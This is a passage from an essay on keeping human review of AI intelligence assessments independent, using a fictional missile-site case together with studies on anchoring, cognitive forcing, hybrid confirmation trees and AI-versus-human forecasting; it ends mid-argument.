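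For Tarn Quarry, the agency decides in advance to investigate any gap of more than 20 points between an analyst's figure and the AI's. If it chose the limit after seeing the figures, it could pick one high enough to avoid any investigation.

### How analysts find out what the AI concluded

The locked record is worth much less if the analysts already knew the AI's conclusion or could guess it, which can happen even if nobody showed them the draft.

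| Leak | How it could happen at Tarn Quarry | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written summaries | A summary turns "lifting equipment" into "missile hoist" | The analyst's record repeats wording or mistakes that are in the summary but not in the original |
| AI search rankings | Reports that mention missiles come at the top | The analyst cites mostly top-ranked reports, while someone who gets them in random order cites others |
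| Briefings by exposed colleagues | A colleague who has read the draft mentions "the missile site" | The record contains a claim that is nowhere in the evidence file |
| Wording of the question | The agency asks how many missiles are in the hall | A person who reads only the question can guess the AI's answer |
| Private use of the same model | Brandt asks the chatbot to "summarise the issues" | The record makes the draft's points in the draft's order, or the chatbot's log contains the query |
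| The assignment itself | The agency orders blind analyses only after alarming drafts | A list of past assignments contains no routine cases |

None of these signs is proof. Two people who read the same reports will sometimes make the same points in the same order, and the most relevant report may belong at the top. A shared mistake is the strongest sign, because the analyst is unlikely to have made it independently.

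Rankings can bias analysts even though they contain no conclusion. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a face looked more like the criminal's when they believed that the software had found it more similar, although the researchers had assigned the similarity scores at random. In this part of the experiment, 74% of participants identified one of the faces as the criminal's, although all of them belonged to innocent people. That figure includes mistakes that people would have made without any scores.

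*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police fingerprint service that is considering removing the scores from its search results and shuffling the candidates. An agency can do the same with reports. Shuffling a thousand reports would make the useful ones hard to find, so date order is better for a large file.

Briefings are harder to control, because people talk about their work. The agency can keep a list of everyone who has opened the draft and ask them not to discuss the case with the blind analysts. *Decision-making at the crime scene* recommends that investigators keep systematic records of the information they receive before and during an examination. Analysts could likewise note who told them what and when. If there is a leak, the agency can use this log to identify which records to treat with caution.

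Private use of the model is probably the hardest leak to detect. If Brandt uses a personal account, the agency has no log of it. Brandt may not think that asking only for a translation or a list of issues breaks the rule, so the rule should name those uses. It should also cover other companies' models, since different models often make the same mistakes.

If an agency orders blind analyses only after alarming drafts, analysts can infer from the assignment that the draft was alarming. Forensic laboratories avoid this problem by mixing cases. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, managers in one laboratory's firearms section select one case a month for the second examiner to review without seeing the original conclusion. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General objected to an FBI plan to make only one verification in each case blind, because verifiers would know that the rest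 were not. It preferred inserting non-matching pairs of prints into a small share of all verifications. An agency could similarly order blind analyses for some drafts that report nothing unusual.

As soon as the records are locked, the agency should also ask the analysts what they think the AI concluded, and why. Adeyemi may guess correctly because some of the evidence points to missiles. But if the guess comes from canteen talk about the quarry, the analysis was not blind.

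### Reveal the AI's analysis and record every change

Adeyemi and Brandt now read the AI's draft. The agency can give them the whole draft at once or reveal it in stages, first the AI's sources, then its reasoning, then its conclusion and probability. Reading it all at once is quicker and closer to how analysts normally work, but revealing it in stages shows more precisely what changed an analyst's mind. If Brandt stays at 55% after reading the sources and reasoning, then jumps to 75% on seeing the AI's estimate of 85%, the number itself probably caused the change.

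The agency also has to decide how freely analysts may revise their answers after seeing the AI's draft. Forbidding all changes would keep the blind answers independent but waste anything useful in the draft, while allowing changes without explanation would make it impossible to tell a correction from deference to the AI. Sequential unmasking is a compromise that limits changes and requires examiners to document them. For an intelligence assessment, it seems enough to allow any change as long as the analyst writes down the old figure, the new one, what in the draft prompted the change, and whether they opened the original source. The locked record of the blind answers stays unchanged.

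These reasons are useful but not conclusive. The experiment with medical students suggested that people are poor judges of whether an AI's influence harmed them. Someone else can check a reason that names a report, but not one that says only that the draft was persuasive.

The analysts should write down their changes before any meeting. The A and B Teams met after finishing their first drafts, and each then revised its draft as it saw fit, according to a CIA memo. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate members of the B Team. In such a meeting, a junior analyst may defer to someone more senior or more eloquent, and the record will then include a change that had little to do with the evidence.

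The AI should not see the human answers too early, either. In a University of Glasgow project, people appraise trials first and the AI does not see their appraisals. This keeps the AI from repeating their answers, as a model often did in the medical trial that Amoei and colleagues cite. At Tarn Quarry the AI finished first, so the analysts' answers did not influence its 85%. If the agency reruns the AI on new evidence, it should leave the analysts' records out of the material.

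### Keep both versions for the decision-maker

After reading the draft, Adeyemi moves from 40% to 70% and Brandt from 55% to 75%. Adeyemi moves 30 of the 45 points between Adeyemi's first answer and the AI's, and Brandt moves 20 of 30, so both give the AI's advice a weight of 0.67.

| | Blind answer | Answer after exposure | Gap to the AI's 85%, before | Gap to the AI's 85%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
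| Adeyemi | 40% | 70% | 45 points | 15 points |
| Brandt | 55% | 75% | 30 points | 10 points |
| Average | 47.5% | 72.5% | 37.5 points | 12.5 points |

In their blind answers, one analyst thought missiles less likely than not and the other thought the odds were about even. A minister who sees only the final figures of 70%, 75% and 85% would naturally conclude that both analysts had examined the evidence and confirmed the AI's finding, with slightly more caution. The three final figures average 77%, but the average is 60% if the analysts' blind answers replace their final ones.

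The minister would also think that Adeyemi and Brandt agreed closely with each other, because they end only 5 points apart. They started 15 points apart, and the gap shrank by two-thirds because each of them moved two-thirds of the way towards the same number. Their later agreement is therefore a poor guide to how clear the evidence is.

A reader who treats the three final figures as independent evidence would make a larger error. Starting from even odds and multiplying by the odds that each figure implies gives about 98%. The same calculation with the blind answers gives 82%. Even 82% is too high if the AI and the analysts relied on some of the same reports, as they almost certainly did.

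The agency's own rule would also fail if it used the final figures. Both blind answers differ from the AI's by more than 20 points, so under the rule either one would trigger an investigation. Once the analysts have seen the AI's answer, neither of their figures differs by that much, and the agency would close the case without asking why the AI was so much more confident than its analysts.

The final figures may still be nearer the truth. Adeyemi wrote that the draft cited a customs record for climate-control equipment, which the human search had missed. Adeyemi had named climate control in advance as something that would matter, and opened the original record to confirm it. Brandt wrote that the AI's analysis was thorough and had weighed the night deliveries more heavily. Brandt named no new evidence. The two changes have the same weight of advice, but a minister has much more reason to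 trust Adeyemi's.

The safest place for the blind answers is in the key judgement, which might read: "Two analysts put the chance of missiles at 40% and 55% before seeing the AI's estimate of 85%, and at 70% and 75% afterwards." The reasons for each change can follow in a few lines, with the locked records attached. A busy reader would miss the blind answers in an annex, and if the agency sent the minister only those answers, it would leave out the customs record.

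## Does judging first give better results?

Blind answers record what an agency's analysts thought before they saw the AI's answer. To test whether blind answers also lead to better final answers, researchers have compared three workflows. In the first, the reviewer sees the AI's answer together with the evidence. In the second, the reviewer answers, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. In the third, the human and the AI answer separately, nobody revises, and a fixed rule combines the answers.

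Judging first often makes people less likely to follow a wrong AI answer. It has no consistent effect on their overall accuracy, partly because they can also become slower to accept a correct answer. In a comparison of ten datasets, separate judgements were more accurate on average than AI advice, but they let through more of the AI's errors.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's findings early or late

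*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) compared the first two workflows in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight marked their findings first, then saw the output and could change their answers.

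Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the group that saw its output first and 89% in the group that judged first. These figures are not very informative by themselves, because the AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked nothing would also have agreed with it 89% of the time. It is more informative to compare how many of the flagged findings radiologists marked as present, which was 71% in the group that saw the output first and 65% in the group that judged first.

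This gap almost disappeared for findings that need immediate medical care (67% and 65%) and was widest for less serious ones (76% and 65%). Perhaps the radiologists looked harder when more was at stake. But the gap was also wide for findings on which experts often disagree, and absent for the rest. A key judgement in an intelligence assessment is usually both important and open to dispute, so it is hard to say which result applies.

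Overall accuracy was 91% for the group that saw the AI's output first and 90% for the group that judged first. The AI alone scored 94%. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which radiologists usually agree, to get a clearer view of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was right about these findings, the group that saw its output first scored 96%, compared with 94% for the group that judged first. When the AI was wrong, the scores were 62% and 66%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

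The difference was larger within the group that judged first. They were right 94% of the time when the AI was right and 66% when it was wrong, although they changed hardly any answers after seeing its output. Most of the errors they shared with the AI must therefore have come from the X-rays themselves. Seeing the AI's output first raised the error rate from 34% to 38% on the cases the AI got wrong, so hiding the output could have prevented only a small share of those errors.

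Judging first did not take noticeably longer. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per X-ray, though individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### Interfaces that make people think before they accept

Designers use the term "cognitive forcing" for features that interrupt a quick, automatic decision. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. Asking people to answer before they see an AI's suggestion is also a form of cognitive forcing.

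In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

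The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The last column is calculated from the other two, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| | All meals | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | about 40% |
| AI suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | about 72% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | about 67% |

Cognitive forcing made little difference to overall accuracy, but it more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. It seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, and because the AI was usually right, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Even with forcing, participants did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

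The three forms did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. An agency that lets its analysts choose their favourite workflow may therefore get the one that catches the fewest mistakes.

The researchers made the simulated AI err on some meals by overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which a person could often see on the plate. People without AI did slightly better on these meals than on the others. A real AI's mistakes tend to fall on cases that people also find hard, as with the dog X-rays, so thinking first will probably catch fewer of them.

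Newer experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites one with 373 participants, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that cognitive forcing helped people more if they enjoyed such thinking.

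*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper, tested giving people only part of an explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. In two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, this reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, where people can check a full explanation quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. Analysts can rarely check an AI's estimate of a foreign leader's intentions that easily.

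### Doctors who diagnosed before seeing the AI's advice

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025) reports the most favorable result for judging first. Doctors diagnosed cases while thinking aloud, either without AI, with AI advice from the start, or with AI advice after an initial diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate, and those without AI were the least accurate. The doctors who diagnosed first were also better than those who saw advice from the start at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

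The radiologists, by contrast, almost ignored advice that contradicted them, possibly because of the form it took. The doctors engaged with the AI's reasoning, whereas the radiologists saw a percentage and perhaps a flag for each of 33 findings. A radiologist who disagreed with a flag had a reason to look again but no argument to consider. An intelligence draft includes reasons, so reviewing one is more like the doctors' task, although reasons can also persuade a reader of something false.

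A 2026 trial of 70 doctors found no clear overall advantage for either order. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports the trial, in which doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The three-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

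As mentioned earlier, GPT-4 often repeated the doctor's diagnoses in this trial when it answered second. The doctors who judged first therefore received advice that their own answers had already influenced. They may have done worse for that reason, not because judging first is a bad idea.

### Why people keep their first answer

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can protect people from its mistakes, but it can also make them rely on the AI too little. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, they must have rejected many good corrections. They found its advice useful on 17% of X-rays, while the radiologists who saw it from the start found it useful on 36%.

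They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they asked for a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. These rates varied a great deal between individuals, but the direction is worrying because a disagreement can't improve a review if nobody raises it.

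Reopening a finished judgement takes effort, and Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though it had improved the results. People were also less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they were more confident, according to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which analysed 206 answers on which 27 people had at first disagreed with the AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching by 42%, after allowing for whether the AI's answer was right. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident.

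A first answer also gives people a way to judge the AI. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations about patients more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgements. An expert who is usually right has some reason to doubt an AI that disagrees, but this means the expert trusts the AI least when it could correct a mistake.

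Some people who judge first still change their minds. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who had answered first improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 of 146 cases after seeing GPT-4's analysis, and made them worse in 12. Recording reasons, as Adeyemi and Brandt did in the missile example, might encourage this kind of revision, because analysts who have written down what would change their mind can more easily admit that they have found it.

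### Separate judgements and a tiebreaker

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a human and an AI judge separately, and a second human settles any disagreement. Neither human sees the AI's answer before judging, and nobody has to change their mind.

Berger and colleagues compared this design with ordinary AI advice in their ten datasets, using over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Besides skin cancer and fake videos, the tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting which offenders the police would arrest again. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.45 points, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 5.3.

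The researchers simulated the tree's decisions instead of testing it in a live experiment. They took answers that people had already given without AI, formed every possible pair of people for each case, and calculated what the tree would have decided. Real tiebreakers would know they were settling a disagreement, which might make them more careful or lead them to guess what the AI had concluded.

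Most of the tasks also had only two possible answers, such as benign or malignant. With more than two, a tiebreaker may not settle the disagreement. For example, if the AI classifies the contents of the hall at Tarn Quarry as missiles and the first analyst thinks they are machinery, the second analyst might say they are ammunition.

The average of 4.45 points appears to count each case equally, and more than half of the cases come from the rearrest predictions, where online workers did the judging and the tree gained 5.8 points. Counting each dataset equally gives an average gain of about 3.4 points. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without AI, the tree improved on advice by 8 points for the least accurate third of participants but by only 1.9 points for the most accurate third. An agency with good analysts would probably see a gain closer to 1.9 points.

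The advice group combined the first two workflows, because people saw the AI's answer from the start in some datasets and gave their own answer first in others. The tree's gain averaged 5.0 points in the three datasets where people answered immediately before seeing the advice, and 2.7 points in the other seven. Three datasets are too few for a firm conclusion, but nothing in them suggests that judging first and then revising would match the tree's accuracy.

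When the AI advice came with explanations, the tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The three where it was less accurate all involved the fake hotel reviews, where people without AI were right only 51% of the time and so were very poor tiebreakers.

Two of the six datasets in a companion paper by Berger and colleagues contain geopolitical forecasts, which are closer to intelligence work. Across all six, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset.

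### A worked example

Let h be the chance that a human is right and m the chance that the AI is right. If all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

hm + h(1−m)h + (1−h)mh

The first term covers cases where the first human and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the first human and the tiebreaker are right but the AI is wrong. The third covers cases where the AI and the tiebreaker are right but the first human is wrong.

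For a human who sees the AI's advice, the formula is

hm + h(1−m)(1−F) + (1−h)mH

H is the chance that a person who disagrees with the AI adopts its answer when that answer is correct, and F is the chance that they adopt it when it is wrong. The formula assumes that people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them.

Suppose the human is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. If errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928, higher than either alone. In the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI adopted 34% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the accuracy of advised humans would be 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.061 = 0.845.

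This comparison favours the tree, because it uses measured behaviour for advised humans and idealised behaviour for the tree. Real tiebreakers share some of the AI's errors. With the rates mentioned earlier (71% right when the AI was right, 47% when it was wrong), the tree's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.038 + 0.128, or about 0.885. That is still four points higher than with advice, but now lower than the AI alone.

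The table applies these figures to 1,000 questions, of which the AI gets 100 wrong. The numbers are rounded.

| Method | Right answers | AI errors corrected | Correct AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Human alone | 800 | 80 | 180 |
| Human with AI advice | 845 | 64 | 119 |
| Tree, independent errors | 928 | 64 | 36 |
| Tree, measured tiebreakers | 885 | 38 | 52 |

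These results depend on rates from datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time on average. People who knew that an AI was right 90% of the time might follow it more often. The calculation also assumes that the first human's errors are independent of the AI's. If those errors instead have the correlation of 0.3 from the earlier ship example, the tree's accuracy drops only slightly, to about 0.88, but the tree corrects just 21 of the AI's 100 errors.

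### Telling good advice from bad

Berger and colleagues explain the weakness of advice with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a faint signal from noise. They treat correct advice as the signal and incorrect advice as the noise. The theory separates how well people can tell the two apart from how willing they are to accept advice in general.

The first quantity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the second is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones become negative. A d′ of zero means people accept good and bad advice equally often. A positive c means they tend to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

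People accepted 34% of good advice and 20% of bad advice, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ is about 0.43 and c is about 0.63). When the AI is much more accurate than the human, even accepting all of its advice can beat the tree. For the fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time, so people could have matched the tree just by taking more of its advice. When the human and the AI are both very accurate, advice can match the tree only if people become much better at spotting bad advice. The model correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

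The same formulas apply to the tiebreakers if we count how often they reached the AI's answer. They did so in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. The tiebreakers were hardly better than advised humans at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The tree's advantage came mainly from ending with the AI's answer more often, since the AI was usually right.

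Changing how an AI presents its advice may have a similar effect. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, the format changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished its correct advice from its mistakes. When they overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who overrode it at random would have introduced three errors for every one corrected.

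### Average accuracy and catching the AI's errors

For a red team, the most important result in the ten datasets is that the tree did worse than humans when the AI was wrong. It was about 12 points less accurate than humans with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than humans without it. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer in 47% of disagreements, whereas advised humans who had started with the right answer kept it in 80%.

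Advised humans mostly kept their first answer, which helped when it was right. They also rejected 66% of the AI's correct answers when these contradicted their own, so the 80% does not show that they were good at detecting errors. The tiebreakers had no earlier answer to keep. They judged cases that the AI had already got wrong, and they often got them wrong too.

The tree still did better on average because the AI was usually right. At the AI's average accuracy of 77%, the tree would get about 80 more answers right per 1,000 questions than advised humans where the AI was right, and about 27 fewer where it was wrong. The tree is therefore the better choice if all mistakes are equally harmful, but advice would be better if accepting a wrong AI answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The difference in harm could easily be that large when a false report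 sends armed personnel onto a foreign ship.

Maximising average accuracy can mean giving up most independent review. In the worked example, advised humans with a d′ of 0.43 would be most accurate if they accepted the AI's answer almost every time they disagreed with it. Their accuracy would rise from 84.5% to about 90%, but they would correct only about four of the AI's 100 errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes accepting advice in this way as merely complying with the system, and reserves "appropriate reliance" for recognising which advice is correct and acting on it.

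An agency that wants the most accurate answers to many routine questions should therefore judge a workflow by its overall accuracy. An agency that wants a red team to find the AI's mistakes should also measure how often reviewers reject wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones. Overall accuracy can hide large differences between workflows. In the experiment with the photographed meals, two workflows with almost the same overall accuracy differed by 19 points when the AI was wrong.

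An agency can also benefit from recording the first analyst's disagreements with the AI, along with the tree's final answer. In the worked example with independent errors, the first analyst disagrees with the AI on 260 of 1,000 questions, and the AI is wrong in 80 of them. The measured tiebreakers would side with the AI in 42 of those 80 cases. If the agency records only the final answer, it loses the first analyst's warning.

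## What to do when the human and the AI disagree

A disagreement is useful only if someone finds out what caused it. At Tarn Quarry, the AI put the chance of missiles at 85%, while Adeyemi and Brandt, without seeing its estimate, put it at 40% and 55%. Both gaps exceed the agency's 20-point limit, so the agency has to investigate. Averaging the figures or trusting whoever is usually right would save time, but wouldn't explain why the AI's estimate was so much higher.

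### Trace the gap to its cause

The investigator first checks that everyone answered the same question, because even careful experts can write a question that has two readings. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. After the final runs, the researchers discovered that two of the questions had not fully specified their conventions, and they had to accept more than one answer. At Tarn Quarry the question named a complete medium-range missile and a date, so the wording probably didn't cause the disagreement.

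The disagreement must then come from a difference in evidence, assumptions or weighing. Sometimes one side has a report that the other never saw. Sometimes both have the report, but one relies on an unstated assumption. Sometimes both accept the same facts but disagree about how strongly they point to missiles. The investigator compares the locked records with the AI's draft, lists each difference, and opens the original source for each one.

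| Point | AI's draft | Blind analysts | Cause of difference | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate control | Cites a customs record | Missed the record | Evidence | The quarry company bought the equipment, but the delivery address is a depot in another town |
| Night deliveries | Treats them as concealment | Brandt found them suspicious | Assumption | A road notice bans heavy lorries from the valley by day |
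| No guard posts | Mentions it briefly | Adeyemi's main reason for doubt | Weighing | Four of Norland's five declared missile stores have guard posts |

Adeyemi had confirmed that the customs record listed climate-control equipment, but had not checked where the equipment went. Adeyemi's move from 40% to 70% therefore depended on an assumption adopted from the AI. An investigator should read a source with the disputed inference in mind, in this case by checking whether the record shows that the equipment went to the hall.

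Disagreements about how much weight evidence deserves are the hardest to settle, because there may be no document to check. It helps to look at how often the same sign appears at sites whose purpose is known. Most of Norland's known missile stores have guard posts, though one in five does not. The lack of guard posts at Tarn Quarry therefore counts against missiles being there, but doesn't rule them out.

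### Bring in a third analyst

The agency now asks a third analyst, Carvalho, who has read none of the analyses, to examine the disputed points. Carvalho starts with the original sources and answers each disputed question in writing, such as whether the climate-control equipment is in the hall. Carvalho reads the three analyses only afterwards, because starting with them would create three anchors instead of one.

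So that Carvalho does not know which analysis is the AI's, a colleague puts all three into the same format, cuts them to a similar length and labels them X, Y and Z at random. Otherwise Carvalho might settle a hard point based on a general opinion of machines, or might not want to contradict Adeyemi, who sits at the next desk. The evidence for hiding the source is indirect, and the West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a supposed human as for a supposed AI, but hiding it takes only perhaps an hour. Carvalho may still be able to tell which analysis is the AI's, for example if it cites 60 reports in four languages, so the agency should ask Carvalho afterwards to guess.

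Carvalho has to explain the gap. The second human in a hybrid confirmation tree only has to pick a side, which would leave the delivery address unexamined. Carvalho concludes that there is a one-in-five chance that the equipment is in the hall. Carvalho would put the chance of missiles at 90% if it is there and 40% if it isn't, which gives 50% overall.

### Decide in advance which disagreements stop action

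The 20-point limit triggers an investigation, but the agency also needs a rule for what actions are allowed during the investigation. It should write this rule before it sees any answers, because afterwards people who want to act will find reasons why this disagreement doesn't matter.

The rule should depend on the action. Ordering more satellite images does little harm if the AI is wrong, so the agency can do that at once. A public accusation is hard to take back. Suppose the minister wants at least a 70% chance of missiles before making one. If any blind answer is below 70%, the minister waits until someone has checked the sources behind each side's main reasons. Answers of 65% and 75% would therefore delay the accusation, while answers of 75% and 98% would start an investigation without delaying it, even though the gap is larger.

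A named person can lift the hold, and has to say which source settled the matter. The hold should not lapse just because the analysts changed their minds after reading the draft. Adeyemi's and Brandt's final answers of 70% and 75% would have let the accusation go ahead based on equipment that may be in another town.

Waiting can also be dangerous, for instance if Norland might move the missiles within hours. The rule therefore needs a deadline, after which the minister receives the conflicting answers and decides. It also needs an independent answer to compare with the AI's. In the Chinese ship case, there may have been no such answer, so the rule might never have applied.

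### What to tell the decision-maker

The average of the AI's answer and the two blind answers is 60%. Three analysts who had read the same reports and each said 60% would produce the same average, and there might be nothing left to check. But at Tarn Quarry, much of the gap depends on where one piece of equipment is, and finding it would move Carvalho's estimate to 90% or 40%. The average also depends on whose answers are included. If the agency ran the AI again and got the same 85%, the average would rise to 66% without any new evidence.

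The minister might receive this instead:

> We do not know whether the hall contains missiles. An AI put the chance at 85%. Two analysts who had not seen its answer put it at 40% and 55%. The AI relied on a customs record showing that the quarry company bought climate-control equipment, but the delivery address is a depot in another town. A third analyst puts the chance at 50%, rising to 90% if the equipment is in the hall and falling to 40% if it is not. A thermal image due on Thursday should show whether the equipment is there. We advise against a public accusation before then.

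In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) argues that a single probability is hard to act on, because decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI could supply those reasons much more cheaply than a team of people. An agency can ask the AI for them, but the delivery address came to light because somebody had disagreed with the AI.

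### When the AI is better than its reviewers

The procedure takes several people several days, and the blind answers may not be worth that effort. If the AI is right far more often than the analysts, most disagreements will come from human mistakes. The agency would then spend most of its effort investigating those mistakes, and each investigation would give someone a chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

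Good evidence shows that people can worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.23. When the AI was the better one, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54, but when the human was better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46.

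One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was right 73% of the time alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI, which was again right 73% of the time alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

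Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Recchia and colleagues note that the loss disappeared among the 2024 review's studies from 2022–23. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined experiments with generative AI and found a loss of 0.35 against the better of the human or the AI alone, or 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and drew on 420 papers, though only 54 experiments had also measured the AI alone.

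These results are a strong argument against letting a weaker analyst overrule a stronger AI. They are weaker evidence about blind parallel analysis, because in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The experiments also scored the final answer, whereas the agency wants to use the human's first answer to decide what to investigate. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task. That might favour having the AI search and a person trace sources, but the comparison was exploratory and the experiments differed in other ways too.

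Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished physics problems from experts. A world specialist could solve most of the problems in about a day or less. The model solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the AI's answer was right in every such case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations.

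An agency that treats the human answer as the standard would record such cases as AI failures. That would be wrong, and so would ignoring them, because the disagreements led the experts to find their own mistakes. If an expert and the AI had made the same mistake, no disagreement would have prompted a second look. This could have happened, since some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

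An expert's chance of being right in a disagreement also depends on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of the same 50 problems, and in one of them it used formulas for five dimensions where the problem had four. An expert who disagreed with Gemini was much more likely to be right than one who disagreed with Astra.

### AI against human forecasters

Physicists can check an answer by redoing the calculation, but many intelligence questions are more like forecasts, which nobody can check until later. AI has likely caught up with the best people at forecasting too. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system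 ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

Results from direct competition are similar. In 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in forecasting a wide variety of events, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people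 on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

Few analysts are superforecasters, so on standard forecasting questions an agency should expect a good AI to be more accurate than the person reviewing it. This is less clear for questions about the effects of a policy, such as whether Norland would move its missiles if the minister accused it. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that experts think they still trail the best superforecasters.

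It is also unclear how much of the AI's accuracy comes from copying market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from a little-known research group, found that superforecasters added far more to the market price than AI did, but it had only one round of human forecasts. There is no public market on what is in the hall at Tarn Quarry. An AI that does well in tournaments by following prices may do worse on secret questions, and the agency would need its own record of the AI's accuracy on them to find out.

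### Disagreement as an alarm

Suppose that the objection is right about accuracy. The AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and the human on only 75%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

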